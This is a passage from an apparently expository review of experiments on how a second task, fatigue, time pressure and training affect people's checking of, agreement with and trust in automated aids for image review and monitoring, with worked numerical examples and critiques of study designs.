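Learning could explain part of this decline. Someone who at first accepts most answers from an aid that is right 60% of the time should accept fewer after seeing it fail. But a perfect reviewer would still accept 60% of its answers, so learning how reliable the aid is doesn't explain why agreement fell below its accuracy. The researchers suggest that evaluating the aid's recommendation is a task in itself, and that tired people stop doing it and judge the picture on their own. Students also left more images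 unopened after about 45 minutes, which may have lowered their agreement scores too.

Accuracy on the tank pictures followed a different course. With the 60% aid, it was fairly stable for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes. The recovery suggests that the students had been making less effort, since being near the end wouldn't restore a lost ability to tell the tanks apart. The curves are uneven, though. Each quarter of an hour contained only seven to nine images of each type, and the aid's accuracy varied a little from one period to the next.

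Everyone in this experiment had several tasks, so it can't separate the effect of having a second task from the effect of working for two hours. It does show that an experiment shorter than 45 minutes may miss the effects of load on checking if those effects grow with time. In both drone experiments, people agreed with the aid less in the conditions where one might expect them to rely on it most.

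### Five seconds for each image

The experiment in *The Effects of System Reliability and Task Uncertainty* (Liu, Jaramillo and Vincenzi, 2015) resembles the situation of a busy reviewer. Participants had five seconds to correct an aid's identification of targets in drone images, while also responding to three secondary tasks typical of drone work. Jaramillo's 2011 master's thesis, which has the same title, appears to describe the same experiment. The aid's reliability and the uncertainty of the targets both affected how long people took over an image, but neither significantly affected their accuracy.

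The experiment crossed two levels of reliability with two levels of target uncertainty, but it had no condition with the image task alone, so it can't show how the secondary tasks affected the review. Accuracy stayed the same when the aid became less reliable. People may have compensated by correcting more of its errors, or the measure may have been too coarse to detect a difference.

Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, gave 24 students a similar task. The aid was right 40% or 80% of the time, and students had 5 or 10 seconds for each image. In every condition, they also had to respond to intruding aircraft, suggested route changes and warning lights.

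| Aid's reliability and time limit | Mean time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 5 seconds | 2.4 s | 85% |
| 40%, 10 seconds | 2.5 s | 86% |
| 80%, 5 seconds | 2.4 s | 86% |
| 80%, 10 seconds | 2.8 s | 78% |

Students were significantly more accurate with 5 seconds than with 10, and significantly faster with the poorer aid. Both results seem odd, but most of the difference comes from one condition, the better aid with the 10-second limit. The researchers suggest that students with 10 seconds were less engaged. With only 24 students and about ten images per condition, results that depend so much on one unusual condition are weak evidence.

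Someone who accepted every answer from the 40% aid should have been right about 40% of the time, so a score of 85% implies that students corrected roughly three quarters of its errors. Yet the researchers attribute the fast responses to students making few clicks to correct the aid. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the accuracy score measured something other than the share of images with a correct final answer.

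Even the five-second limit may not have been very tight, since students used less than half of it on average. When they ran out of time, the system accepted the aid's answer, so a reviewer who was too busy to answer would have been counted as agreeing with the aid. In Lin's experiment, the same reviewer would have been counted as disagreeing when answers needed confirmation, so neither score would show what the reviewer thought.

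### Recent studies of AI-aided image reading

Newer experiments on medical images have mostly varied the AI's advice and not the reader's other work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), for example, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, or bulging blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and the AI marked at least one nonexistent aneurysm in half of the scans. This design can show how false alarms affect a reader, but it includes no second task.

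Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effects, in an experiment summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

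These readers followed many wrong suggestions even without a second task, so high agreement with a faulty aid does not prove that a reviewer was too busy to check it. Inexperienced readers who already get 80% of the misleading cases wrong also have little room to do worse. An experiment that adds a second task would therefore be more likely to show an effect if it used experts or less persuasive advice.

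Knowing that an aid is poor may not stop people from following it. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. This makes it more plausible that people in the insurgent search agreed more with the worst aid even though they apparently did not think any better of it.

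Outside medicine, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which people identified distorted images with the help of AI labels. They had five minutes for 30 images, an average of 10 seconds each, and could either follow the AI or pick one of 16 categories themselves. Spending longer on one image left less time for the others, so they had to divide their time much as a reviewer with a second task does. But everyone had the same time limit, and the groups differed only in how they were paid. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) studies changes in load, but defines load as the number of cases of one kind that a person must classify in a fixed time.

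The usual argument is about how workload affects people's use of AI, but researchers have also studied how AI affects workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews several trials in which software that drafts clinical notes reduced doctors' workload or burnout.

Hospitals would have good reason to want the missing experiment. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of errors in reading mammograms, lists multitasking and phone messages among the causes of missed findings, and recommends AI as a second reader partly because distraction doesn't affect it. That protects the patient only if the radiologist, who may still be distracted, pays enough attention to what the AI flags. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports estimates that radiologists may be interrupted every 4 to 12 minutes. In the same article's survey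 of 35 radiologists in southern France, 80% interpreted more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, or less than 12 minutes per scan. At those rates, a radiologist could easily be interrupted once or twice while reading a scan.

Unlike the second tasks in the drone experiments, an interruption normally leaves the scan available afterwards, so a reader with enough time can still complete every check. But a reader who returns to a half-searched image may not remember which parts they have examined, and may accept an AI's "no finding" for a region they never looked at. To test this, researchers could interrupt readers during half of the cases in a study like Dratsch and colleagues', record where they looked before and after each interruption, and ask them at the end how often the AI had been right.

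### Results by experiment

The table shows whether a heavier load changed each of the three outcomes. Only the first two rows compare one task with two. Lin compared groups with lighter and heavier side work, and the two-hour experiment compared earlier with later periods.

| Experiment | Comparison | Checking | Agreement | Reliability judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgent search | With and without a radio task | Not recorded | Rose with the 55% aid, from 7.4 to 8.5 of about 16 labels | No reported effect |
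| Phillips and Madhavan | With and without a counting task | Not recorded | Small changes in both directions, with borderline *p*-values | For bags with a knife, fell from 57% to 50% with an auditory task and hardly changed with a visual one; no significant change for other bags |
| Lin | 102 or 820 side events in an hour | Fell: unopened images rose from 3.9 to 8.4 | Fell from 75% to 70% for tanks, partly because of the scoring; little change for diamonds | No comparison reported; trust measured instead |
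| Two-hour drone experiment | Earlier and later in the session | Fell: more unopened images after 45 minutes | Fell for tanks; no clear trend for diamonds | Not tracked |
| Liu and colleagues (2015) | Aid's reliability and target uncertainty, always with three other tasks | No test of load | No test of load | No test of load |
| Liu and colleagues (2017) | Aid's reliability and time per image, always with three other tasks | No test of a second task | No test of a second task | No test of a second task |

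## Whether load raises or lowers trust

Researchers have made opposite predictions about how a heavier load affects trust, the attitude that an aid will help. One is that busy people trust an aid more, because they overlook its errors or need its help. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) cites earlier work in which a heavier workload raised trust and made people complacent even about unreliable automation. The other prediction is that busy people trust an aid less, because they haven't seen enough of its work to be confident in it.

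Load can raise or lower trust even when reviewers learn in the same way. Suppose an aid gets 28 of 40 answers right (70%). A reviewer's initial opinion counts as ten imagined answers, and the reviewer adds the real answers to these, as in Guo and Yang's model with equal weights for successes and failures. A sceptic imagines that five of the ten were right, and an optimist imagines nine.

| What the reviewer does | Sceptic's trust | Optimist's trust |
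|---|---|---|
| Checks all 40 answers | 66% | 74% |
| Checks 20 and leaves out the rest | 63% | 77% |
| Checks 20 and counts the rest as correct | 78% | 86% |

Seeing less of the aid's work lowers trust only if the reviewer started with a lower opinion of the aid than it deserved. Assuming that unchecked answers are correct raises trust whether or not the reviewer's opinion started too low.

There is some evidence that busy people overlook more errors. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. They detected fewer of the automation's failures when their workload was high. Overall, they overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unnoticed misses make an aid seem better than it is.

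### A joystick and an alarm

Much of the evidence for the second prediction comes from experiments at Old Dominion University in Virginia. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square while an alarm monitors four engine gauges. The experimenters vary the load by making the circle drift more often, so everyone does both tasks in both conditions.

*Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) summarises the first of these experiments, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018). The alarm was 70% reliable throughout, but people trusted it less when tracking was harder. *Performance-based* trust (what the alarm does) and *process-based* trust (how it works) fell, but *purpose-based* trust (why its designers built it) did not. Karpinsky and colleagues reasoned that people who had to attend more to tracking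 saw less of the alarm's behaviour and misjudged it.

Sato and colleagues suspected that people had neglected the alarm because doing poorly had no consequences for them. They told half of their 40 participants that poor performance would mean repeating the experiment, a threat they never carried out. Each participant did two 20-minute blocks, one with easier tracking and one with harder tracking, and rated their trust halfway through each.

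On the performance questions, which give a score from 5 to 60, people without the threat trusted the alarm less when tracking was harder (42.8 against 46.3), while people with the threat trusted it more (48.5 against 45.2). Sato and colleagues assessed this evidence with *Bayes factors*. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a factor below 1 favours no effect. The factor was 4.6 for the difference between the groups' responses to load, but only 0.75 for the fall without the threat and 1.9 for the rise with it. The threat therefore probably changed how load affected trust, but neither the fall nor the rise has much support on its own.

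The harder tracking also didn't feel much harder. Mean workload was 51.7 with harder tracking and 49.8 with easier tracking, on a scale from 6 to 126, and the share of time people spent looking at the gauges didn't clearly change. If load barely changed, the experiment provides little evidence about load's effect on trust.

Trust ratings may have risen under threat because people needed the alarm more. One of the questions was whether they agreed that "For me to perform well, I can rely on the automated aid to function". Someone who must do well while busy with another task could rate this highly because they have no alternative, even if they haven't seen the alarm perform any better.

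### When tracking comes first

*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) varied both the difficulty and the importance of tracking. (It also reverses the 2019 result, citing it as a fall in trust only under high risk.) Forty students took part, and the analysis covers 34, with 17 in each of two groups. The students tracked the circle, managed fuel and responded to the alarm on the gauges. The alarm went off 40 times in each 20-minute block, 28 times correctly and 12 times falsely. It never missed a fault, and its 70% "reliability" was the share of alarms that were correct (its positive predictive value).

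The tracking-priority group aimed to track one standard deviation better than they had in practice, and the "equal priority" group aimed to track one standard deviation worse. The name "equal priority" is misleading because that group was told to let their tracking get worse, not to treat the three tasks equally.

This time the harder tracking did feel harder, with a mean workload of 77 against 66. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked.

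| Measure | Easier tracking | Harder tracking | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the tracking display | 32% | 46% | 68,500 |
| Time looking at the gauges and alarm | 13% | 11% | 15 |
| Time looking at the fuel display | 45% | 36% | 7,300 |
| Performance-based trust, equal-priority group | 45.5 | 40.4 | 17 |
| Performance-based trust, tracking-priority group | 42.8 | 42.8 | 0.25 |

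Averaged over the groups, performance-based trust fell from 44.2 to 41.6 (Bayes factor 3.2), and the whole fall came from the equal-priority group. The paper prints these two means in reverse order, but the group means show that trust fell.

The researchers had predicted the opposite. They thought load lowered trust by leading people to put tracking first, so trust should have fallen only in the group told to do that. After seeing the results, they suggested that putting tracking first had kept students from shifting their attention to the alarm, which left them with too little information to form a view of it.

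On this account, students who put tracking first might have kept their initial opinion in both blocks, while the others learned from the alarm and changed their minds. The trust scores fit this, since the tracking-priority group's score of 42.8 is between the other group's two scores. But Sato and colleagues didn't report a trust rating from before the first block, so we don't know whether 42.8 reflects the group's initial opinion.

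The gaze data fit the account less well. If priority had blocked the effect of load on attention to the alarm, only the equal-priority group should have looked at the gauges less when tracking was harder. The Bayes factors did not support such a difference. The tracking-priority group also looked at the gauges less overall (10% of the time versus 14%) but trusted the alarm about as much on average (42.8 versus 43.0). Seeing less of the alarm doesn't seem to be enough to lower trust.

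Looking time also fell only slightly, from 13% to 11% of a 20-minute block, a drop of 24 seconds, or 0.6 seconds per alarm. If this made the students miss the outcome of 15% of the alarms, the sceptic in the tally example would lower their trust by only about half a point out of 100. The equal-priority group's trust fell by 5.1 points, which is 9% of the questionnaire's range. Trust scores and tallies are different scales, so this comparison is rough, but a shortage of evidence alone would probably not produce so large a fall.

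Alternatively, students may have blamed the alarm for their own difficulties. All five performance questions mention helping the person to "perform well", and students tracked much less accurately in the harder block. But this should have affected the tracking-priority group at least as much, because they missed their tracking target by a wide margin there, while the equal-priority group came close to theirs.

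The difference between the groups may also not be real, since its Bayes factor was only 3.5. Someone who had given such a difference a 50% chance should now be about 78% sure of it. Someone who had given it a 25% chance, perhaps because the researchers expected the reverse, should be only 54% sure. Process-based trust also fell when tracking was harder (a Bayes factor of 23), and the instructions did not clearly change that. Putting tracking first therefore removed the effect of load on only one of the two kinds of trust that load had lowered.

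Load and priority had no clear effect on scores on a general 12-item trust questionnaire, which comes closer than the performance questions to asking for a reliability judgement. *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking* (Sato, Jackson and Yamani, 2024) reports a later experiment in which the number of interruptions affected how fast people responded but not their trust.

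### Looking less and trusting more

In the Old Dominion explanation, people who look at an aid less come to trust it less. But according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, other researchers usually take frequent looks at the automation as a sign of distrust, because people monitor what they doubt. The disbelievers in Chung and Yang's drone experiment behaved this way.

Distrust can make people look at an aid more, and looking can give them reasons to trust it. A correlation between gaze and trust combines these two effects, so it could be positive, negative or near zero. When load reduces looking, a researcher who treats fewer looks as a sign of trust will draw the wrong conclusion, because a busy person may look at an aid less even if they doubt it.

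The pattern of looking may matter as well as the amount. *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from an experiment by Sato and colleagues, measuring how unpredictably people's eyes moved between displays. People with less predictable eye movements reported higher performance-based trust. They may have sampled the alarm more freely and seen more of its successes, or they may have felt free to look around because they trusted it; the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

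### Choosing a route for a convoy

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) also reports lower trust among people with a higher workload, but in a very different task. In the study, 126 students had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map of past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity pointed to one route as the safest, while an intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Each student made a single choice, then rated their trust in the map and in the officer, and then their workload.

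Students whose workload rating was one standard deviation higher trusted the map about a quarter of a standard deviation less. Workload didn't significantly predict trust in the officer. The researchers suggest that assessing the map took effort that students with a high workload couldn't spare. Students who saw more risk in the situation trusted the officer more, but not the map.

No one in this study had a second task, and the researchers measured workload without varying it. A student who found the map confusing could have rated the work as harder and the map as less trustworthy, even if workload had no effect on trust. Ranes and colleagues cite research in which losing trust in unreliable automation led people to report more workload. The workload score was also a poor measure. Its internal consistency was 0.49, below the usual minimum of 0.7, perhaps because questions about physical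 effort make little sense for an online survey.

*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on apparently the same students, reports that trust varied with workload but the choice of route did not. A single choice per student is a crude measure, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, students who trusted the map less were not clearly less likely to act on it.

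### Aviators who could switch the automation on

Ranes and colleagues separated trust from use more directly in a study of 17 US Army aviators. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did tracking, monitoring, radio and fuel tasks at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on a task fell too low. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators completed the 12-item trust questionnaire after each trial.

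In Ranes and colleagues' study, neither participants' general trust in automation nor their trust scores after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. Their mean workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. In this study, "compliance" means following a prompt to hand over a task, not accepting a "target present" answer.

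With only 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators rated their trust in the automation as a whole but decided whether to use it separately for each task. They switched it on unprompted more often for tracking and fuel than for radio and monitoring, so one trust score per trial could hardly have predicted their choices. Use also didn't differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability, perhaps because the aviators found both good enough.

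The study is a weaker test of load than its design suggests. Within each trial, difficulty followed the sequence 3-9-6-9-3 or 9-3-9-6-9. These average 6 and 7.2, so comparing them reveals little about heavy load. The link between workload and prompts comes from the aviators' own ratings at different moments, when other things had also changed. Ranes and colleagues report no test of whether load changed trust itself.

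*Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), another experiment with simulated flight tasks, found a similar result. People monitored worse when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable, and their trust appeared to have little effect on their monitoring.

### From gauges to images

None of these experiments involved reviewing automated image classifications, and a check in the Old Dominion task differs from a search of a packed bag. The alarm told students when to look, and to respond correctly to a true alarm, they had to find and click the faulty gauge. They made errors on only 9% of true alarms with harder tracking, compared with 6% with easier tracking. The added load mostly slowed their responses, from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds. An image reviewer can often accept a classification without looking at the image, so the same load could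 prevent many more checks.

The alarm also gave false alarms but never missed a fault, so a busy student could not come to trust it more by overlooking its misses. Sato and colleagues left misses out because Karpinsky and colleagues had found no difference in trust between the two kinds of error. That finding may not hold for images, where a reviewer must search the whole image to find a missed weapon and nothing prompts the search. The Old Dominion results could therefore understate the chance that load raises trust in an image classifier.

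Lower trust scores do not show that students thought the alarm was right less often, because Sato and colleagues did not ask them to estimate its reliability in either of the two load experiments. A student could know that about 70% of the alarms were true and still doubt that the alarm would help them while they struggled with the joystick.

When a second task makes reviewers skip checks, agreement can rise while trust falls. Suppose the sceptic in the tally example always checks correctly. With time to check all 40 answers, they accept the 28 correct ones, so agreement is 70% and trust is 66%. If a second task halves the number of checks, they accept 14 of the 20 answers they check. If they also accept the 20 they don't check, agreement rises to 85%. But if they leave those 20 out of the tally, trust falls to 63%, because they have seen fewer correct answers to outweigh their initial doubts.

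This reviewer accepts the answers unchecked because checking takes too much effort, and accepting them can be the better choice even if the reviewer doubts the aid. Trust may also stay level, for example if the reviewer's initial opinion of the aid matches its true reliability, or if they are too busy to revise that opinion. Either could explain the result of the insurgent search, where agreement with the worst aid rose and reliability judgements apparently stayed the same.

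Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) used a task much closer to image review in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. Twelve people worked with an aid that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. Two classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could open a screen with a visual image, a thermal image and other data, then agree or disagree. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking took time away from the map.

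Rindfuss and colleagues recorded button clicks and trust ratings. They varied the aid's reliability (67% or 84%) and how it explained its confidence, but not the load. If they removed the map task from half of the sessions and asked for a percentage estimate of reliability alongside each trust rating, they could use the same setup to measure how a second task changes checking, agreement, trust and reliability judgements in the same people.

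## What practice on the review task alone leaves out

Suppose a screener spends a week only reviewing X-ray images with an aid. They learn what a knife looks like from the side and from the end, which harmless objects the aid tends to flag, and how to enter an answer. In the second week, they also have to answer a radio. The first week gave them no practice in deciding when to turn from the bag to the radio, or which checks to skip when there isn't time for all of them.

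Practising the review alone still helps, because it makes checks faster. In the earlier time budget, a reviewer had to steer for 7 seconds in every 10, and each check took an extra second for looking across and back. If the steering could wait during a check, they could check six images in ten at 4 seconds per check, seven at 3 seconds, and all ten at 2 seconds. Until their checks are fast enough to cover every image, they have to choose which to skip, and a reviewer who practised with nothing else to do has never had to make that choice.

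### Practising the parts or the whole

In *part-task training*, people practise the parts of a job separately before putting them together. In *whole-task training*, they do everything together from the start. Learning image review first and adding a radio later is part-task training.

In *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, produced for the US Army, Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014) combined 65 comparisons of part-task and whole-task training from 22 studies. They calculated a *transfer ratio* by dividing the later whole-task performance of people trained on the parts by that of people trained on the whole task. The overall ratio was 0.87, a 13% disadvantage for part-task training. There was no disadvantage when people had to do the parts one after another in the final task, but the ratio fell to 0.71 when they had to do them at the same time.

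Plott and colleagues conclude that people need to practise *timesharing*, the skill of dividing attention between tasks, and that they can do this only with the whole task. The analysis treated several comparisons from one study as if they were independent, so the figures are less precise than 65 comparisons would suggest. The disadvantage of practising tasks separately was smaller for harder tasks (a ratio of 0.83, against 0.60 for easier ones). Searching a packed bag is hard, so a beginner may have good reason to learn it separately first.

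The team's own experiment was much closer to image review. Trainees drove a small ground robot by remote control while using its camera to find vehicles and identify them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Some practised driving, detecting and identifying separately in a simulator, some practised them together, and some did both. A week later, they all did the whole task with a real robot, repeating it until they met a standard that included finding and identifying every vehicle without a collision.

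Between 70% and 80% of trainees in every group reached the standard, and those who had practised only the parts in the simulator did no worse than those who had practised only the whole. The trainees could repeat the test, so those who had never combined the tasks could learn to while taking it. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the ratio of 0.71.

A fourth group practised the parts in the simulator and again on the real robot. They had fewer collisions and spent 46% less time on the real robot during the tests than the other groups. Plott and colleagues suggest that these trainees already knew how the real robot handled, so they could concentrate on timesharing. But no group had extra practice at the whole task on the real robot, so the experiment can't show that practising the parts separately was a better use of that time.

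### What people learn by doing two tasks together

Psychologists have tried to separate the skill of combining tasks from skill at each task. Schubert, Liepelt and colleagues (2017), in *Transferability of Dual-Task Coordination Skills after Practice with Changing Component Tasks*, gave 16 people 15 practice sessions with a visual task and a sound task. In one version, participants pressed a key to show where a circle had appeared and said "one", "two" or "three" to identify a tone. Half always did the tasks separately, and the other half sometimes did them together. The pictures, sounds and rules changed every session or two so that nobody could rely on a few well-practised responses. In the 16th session, everyone did the tasks together, and those who had practised them together performed better.

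*A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* (2024) builds on the bottleneck theory, which holds that people can choose only one response at a time. After choosing the first response, a person has to recall the rules for the second task before choosing the second response. People who have practised the tasks together seem to do this faster. According to the paper, they learn to hold both sets of rules ready from the start, while people who practise one task at a time learn to devote their whole working memory to it because they don't need it for anything else.

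Each group had only eight people, and the circles and tones in the final session had also appeared in earlier ones, so it didn't test people on entirely new tasks. More recent studies disagree about how far the skill extends. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes it as independent of the particular tasks, so that people can use it in combinations they haven't practised. In *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer*, Bender, Filmer and colleagues (2017) found gains only in the tasks people had trained on. If they are right, reviewing images while answering a radio would do little to prepare someone for reviewing images while steering.

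The skill in these experiments is also only part of what a reviewer needs. Schubert and colleagues' participants had 2 seconds to respond, so switching between rules faster could save them only a fraction of the time a 4-second check takes. They had to respond to both tasks every time. A busy reviewer saves much more time by skipping a check, and has to learn which checks to skip.

### Shifting priorities during practice

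*Variable-priority training*, which the psychologist Daniel Gopher and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, comes closer to teaching this. People practise the whole task, but the trainer tells them to emphasise one part for a while and then another. A screener who monitors a radio while checking X-ray images of bags might prioritise the images for ten minutes, then the radio, then treat them equally. Lussier et al. (2017) cite Gopher's argument that, for fast tasks with several demands on attention, such as driving, this works better than practising each part in a separate block.

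Many of the tests have used *Space Fortress*, a video game in which players steer a ship, shoot at a fortress and deal with mines at the same time. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy*, one group spent five sessions both practising parts of the game separately and shifting priorities between them, then ten sessions shifting priorities within the full game. The other group always tried for the highest total score.

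*Identifying training modalities to improve multitasking in older adults* (Bier, de Boysson and Belleville, 2014) cites two studies that found players mastered this game better after variable-priority training. In *Training for Attentional Control in Dual Task Settings* (Kramer, Larish and Strayer, 1995), young and old adults learned to monitor a display while doing arithmetic with letters of the alphabet. Those who shifted priorities learned both tasks faster and reached a higher level than those who kept the priorities fixed. They also did better on a new pair of tasks, which involved scheduling and memory. In Plott and colleagues' analysis, variable-priority training had a transfer ratio of 1.27, a 27% advantage.

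Two studies by Bherer and colleagues found no such advantage. Bier and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were too simple and the computer set the pace, which left people little room to adjust their attention. Reviewers who get a fixed few seconds for each image don't set their own pace either, so they may benefit less than video game players.

Bier and colleagues' own experiment separated the effect of doing two tasks at once from the effect of changing priorities between them. Forty-two healthy older adults practised spotting red rectangles and judging equations such as "N + 2 = P" (true, because P is two letters after N). One group practised the tasks separately, another did them together with equal attention to each, and a third did them together with changing priorities. The third group had a target for each block. For example, someone who got 75% of the equations right when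 doing only that task had to get 60% right when told to give it 80% of their attention. After each block, people in this group estimated their score before seeing it.

All three groups got better at the equations when that was their only task. The group with equal priorities also became better at dividing their attention, but only the third group became better at shifting it when instructed. A screener needs this ability to put the radio first during an emergency and the bags first at other times. However, each group had only about 14 people. The experiment also didn't involve an automated aid, so nobody had to decide whether a check was worth making.

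### Reliability judgements carried over from practice

Reviewers also form an opinion of the aid during practice and bring it to the job. Suppose someone practises on 100 images, checks every answer without error and finds the aid right 90% of the time. They then start a job with a second task and have time to check only 20 of the next 100 images, chosen at random. The table compares their average judgement of the aid at the end, if they count every check they have made, with that of two other reviewers.

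| Reviewer | Aid still 90% reliable | Aid now 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Practised alone, then checks 20 of 100 | 90% | 87% |
| Practised alone, then checks all 100 | 90% | 80% |
| No practice, checks 20 of 100 | 90% | 70% |

If the aid hasn't changed, the second task does no visible harm, even though it eliminates four fifths of the checks. An experimenter who gave people practice on the review task alone and then tested them with the same aid might conclude that load doesn't affect reliability judgements. If the aid has got worse, a busy reviewer who had the same practice judges its reliability 17 points too high. The unpractised reviewer's judgement is right on average, but it is based on only 20 images and would typically be off by about 9 points in either direction.

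Reliability judgements can also become outdated even when the aid's accuracy hasn't changed. Trainers often use a higher proportion of targets than people will see at work. If half of the practice bags contained a weapon, 70% of the aid's alarms in the 1,000-bag example would be correct, compared with 37% at the checkpoint. A screener at the checkpoint would be right to believe that the aid was still correct for 70% of bags overall, but if they also expected 70% of its alarms to be correct, they would accept too many without checking.

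Reviewers can form an opinion of an aid before any practice, from what other people say about it. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told each participant that the automation was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. The true figure was 75%. They tracked participants' perceptions and use of the automation over time, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that people adjust their judgements with experience.

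As with the sceptic and the optimist in the previous section, people who see less of the aid's work should stay closer to their initial opinion. Suppose they give the introduction as much weight as 20 of the aid's answers. After 40 answers from an aid that is right 75% of the time, someone who was told it was 90% reliable will judge it 80% reliable, and someone who was told 60% will judge it 70% reliable. If a second task lets them see only 20 of those answers, they will judge it 82.5% and 67.5% reliable, but the average of the two judgements will still be 75%.

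### Practising with an aid that fails

Trainers can let people see the aid fail instead of only warning them that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two approaches with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared about once a minute.

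During an hour of training, the system developed ten faults. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid then detected all ten faults for half of the students and missed two for the other half. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told the second group how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test after training, the aid worked perfectly for the first nine faults, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

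| Measure | Warning only | Warning and two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

With groups of this size, the percentages for the first miss imply about 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference had almost vanished by the second miss. A single miss during the test seems to have taught the warned students as much as two misses in training had taught the others. They could learn from it because the spacecraft's readings kept getting worse until the fault was obvious. A screener who passes a weapon that the aid missed may never find out, so screeners would have to learn this in training.

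The training had no effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students carried out the repair for the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the opposite. In that experiment the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and students then checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn about the kind of failure they have seen, not about the aid as a whole. By the same logic, a screener who trained with an aid that gave false alarms but missed nothing might check alarms and neglect clearances.

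Seeing failures also doesn't guarantee that people will check effectively. Of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 20% had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have looked at the numbers without thinking about them, or misunderstood them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from following wrong advice. The 74% figure supports the second conclusion. The first is compatible with Bahner and colleagues' results if "practice" means more time with an aid that works well, which is what the warned students had.

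Adding failures to training can distort trainees' judgements of an aid's reliability. If an aid misses 2% of weapons, a trainee would need to see about 100 weapons to encounter two misses. Making the aid miss 20% instead gives the trainee many more chances to learn from its errors, but also a false idea of how often it makes them. Telling the trainee the true rate afterwards might correct this, although the ship experiments suggest that people don't always adopt the figures they are given.

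Bahner and colleagues gave both groups the same side tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether seeing failures while practicing without side tasks makes people check more once they are busy. To test this, experimenters would need to train some people with failures and some without, then give half of each group a second task.

### Why a practice session is a poor baseline

Most experiments begin with practice on the review alone. Using those practice scores as the "one task" condition can confuse the effect of the second task with the effects of other changes. In Phillips and Madhavan's baggage experiment, for example, the students had no aid and were new to the task on day one. By the block with the second task on day two, they had an aid and had already screened 100 or 300 bags.

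If students found more knives on day one than in the block with the second task, the second task might be responsible, but so might misleading advice from the aid or fatigue in a longer session. If they found fewer on day one, inexperience might be the reason. Day one also can't provide a baseline for how often students agreed with the aid or how reliable they judged it to be, because they had no aid that day. Phillips and Madhavan used day one only to bring the students to a similar level. They compared the two blocks of day two, with half of the students doing the second task in the first block and half in the second block.

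An example shows how much the order matters. Suppose reviewers with no other work catch 80% of the aid's errors in their first block, experience adds 10 points in the second block, and a second task subtracts 18 points in either block.

| Order | First block | Second block | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone, then both tasks | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Both tasks, then review alone | 62% | 90% | 28 points |
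| Average of the two orders | – | – | 18 points |

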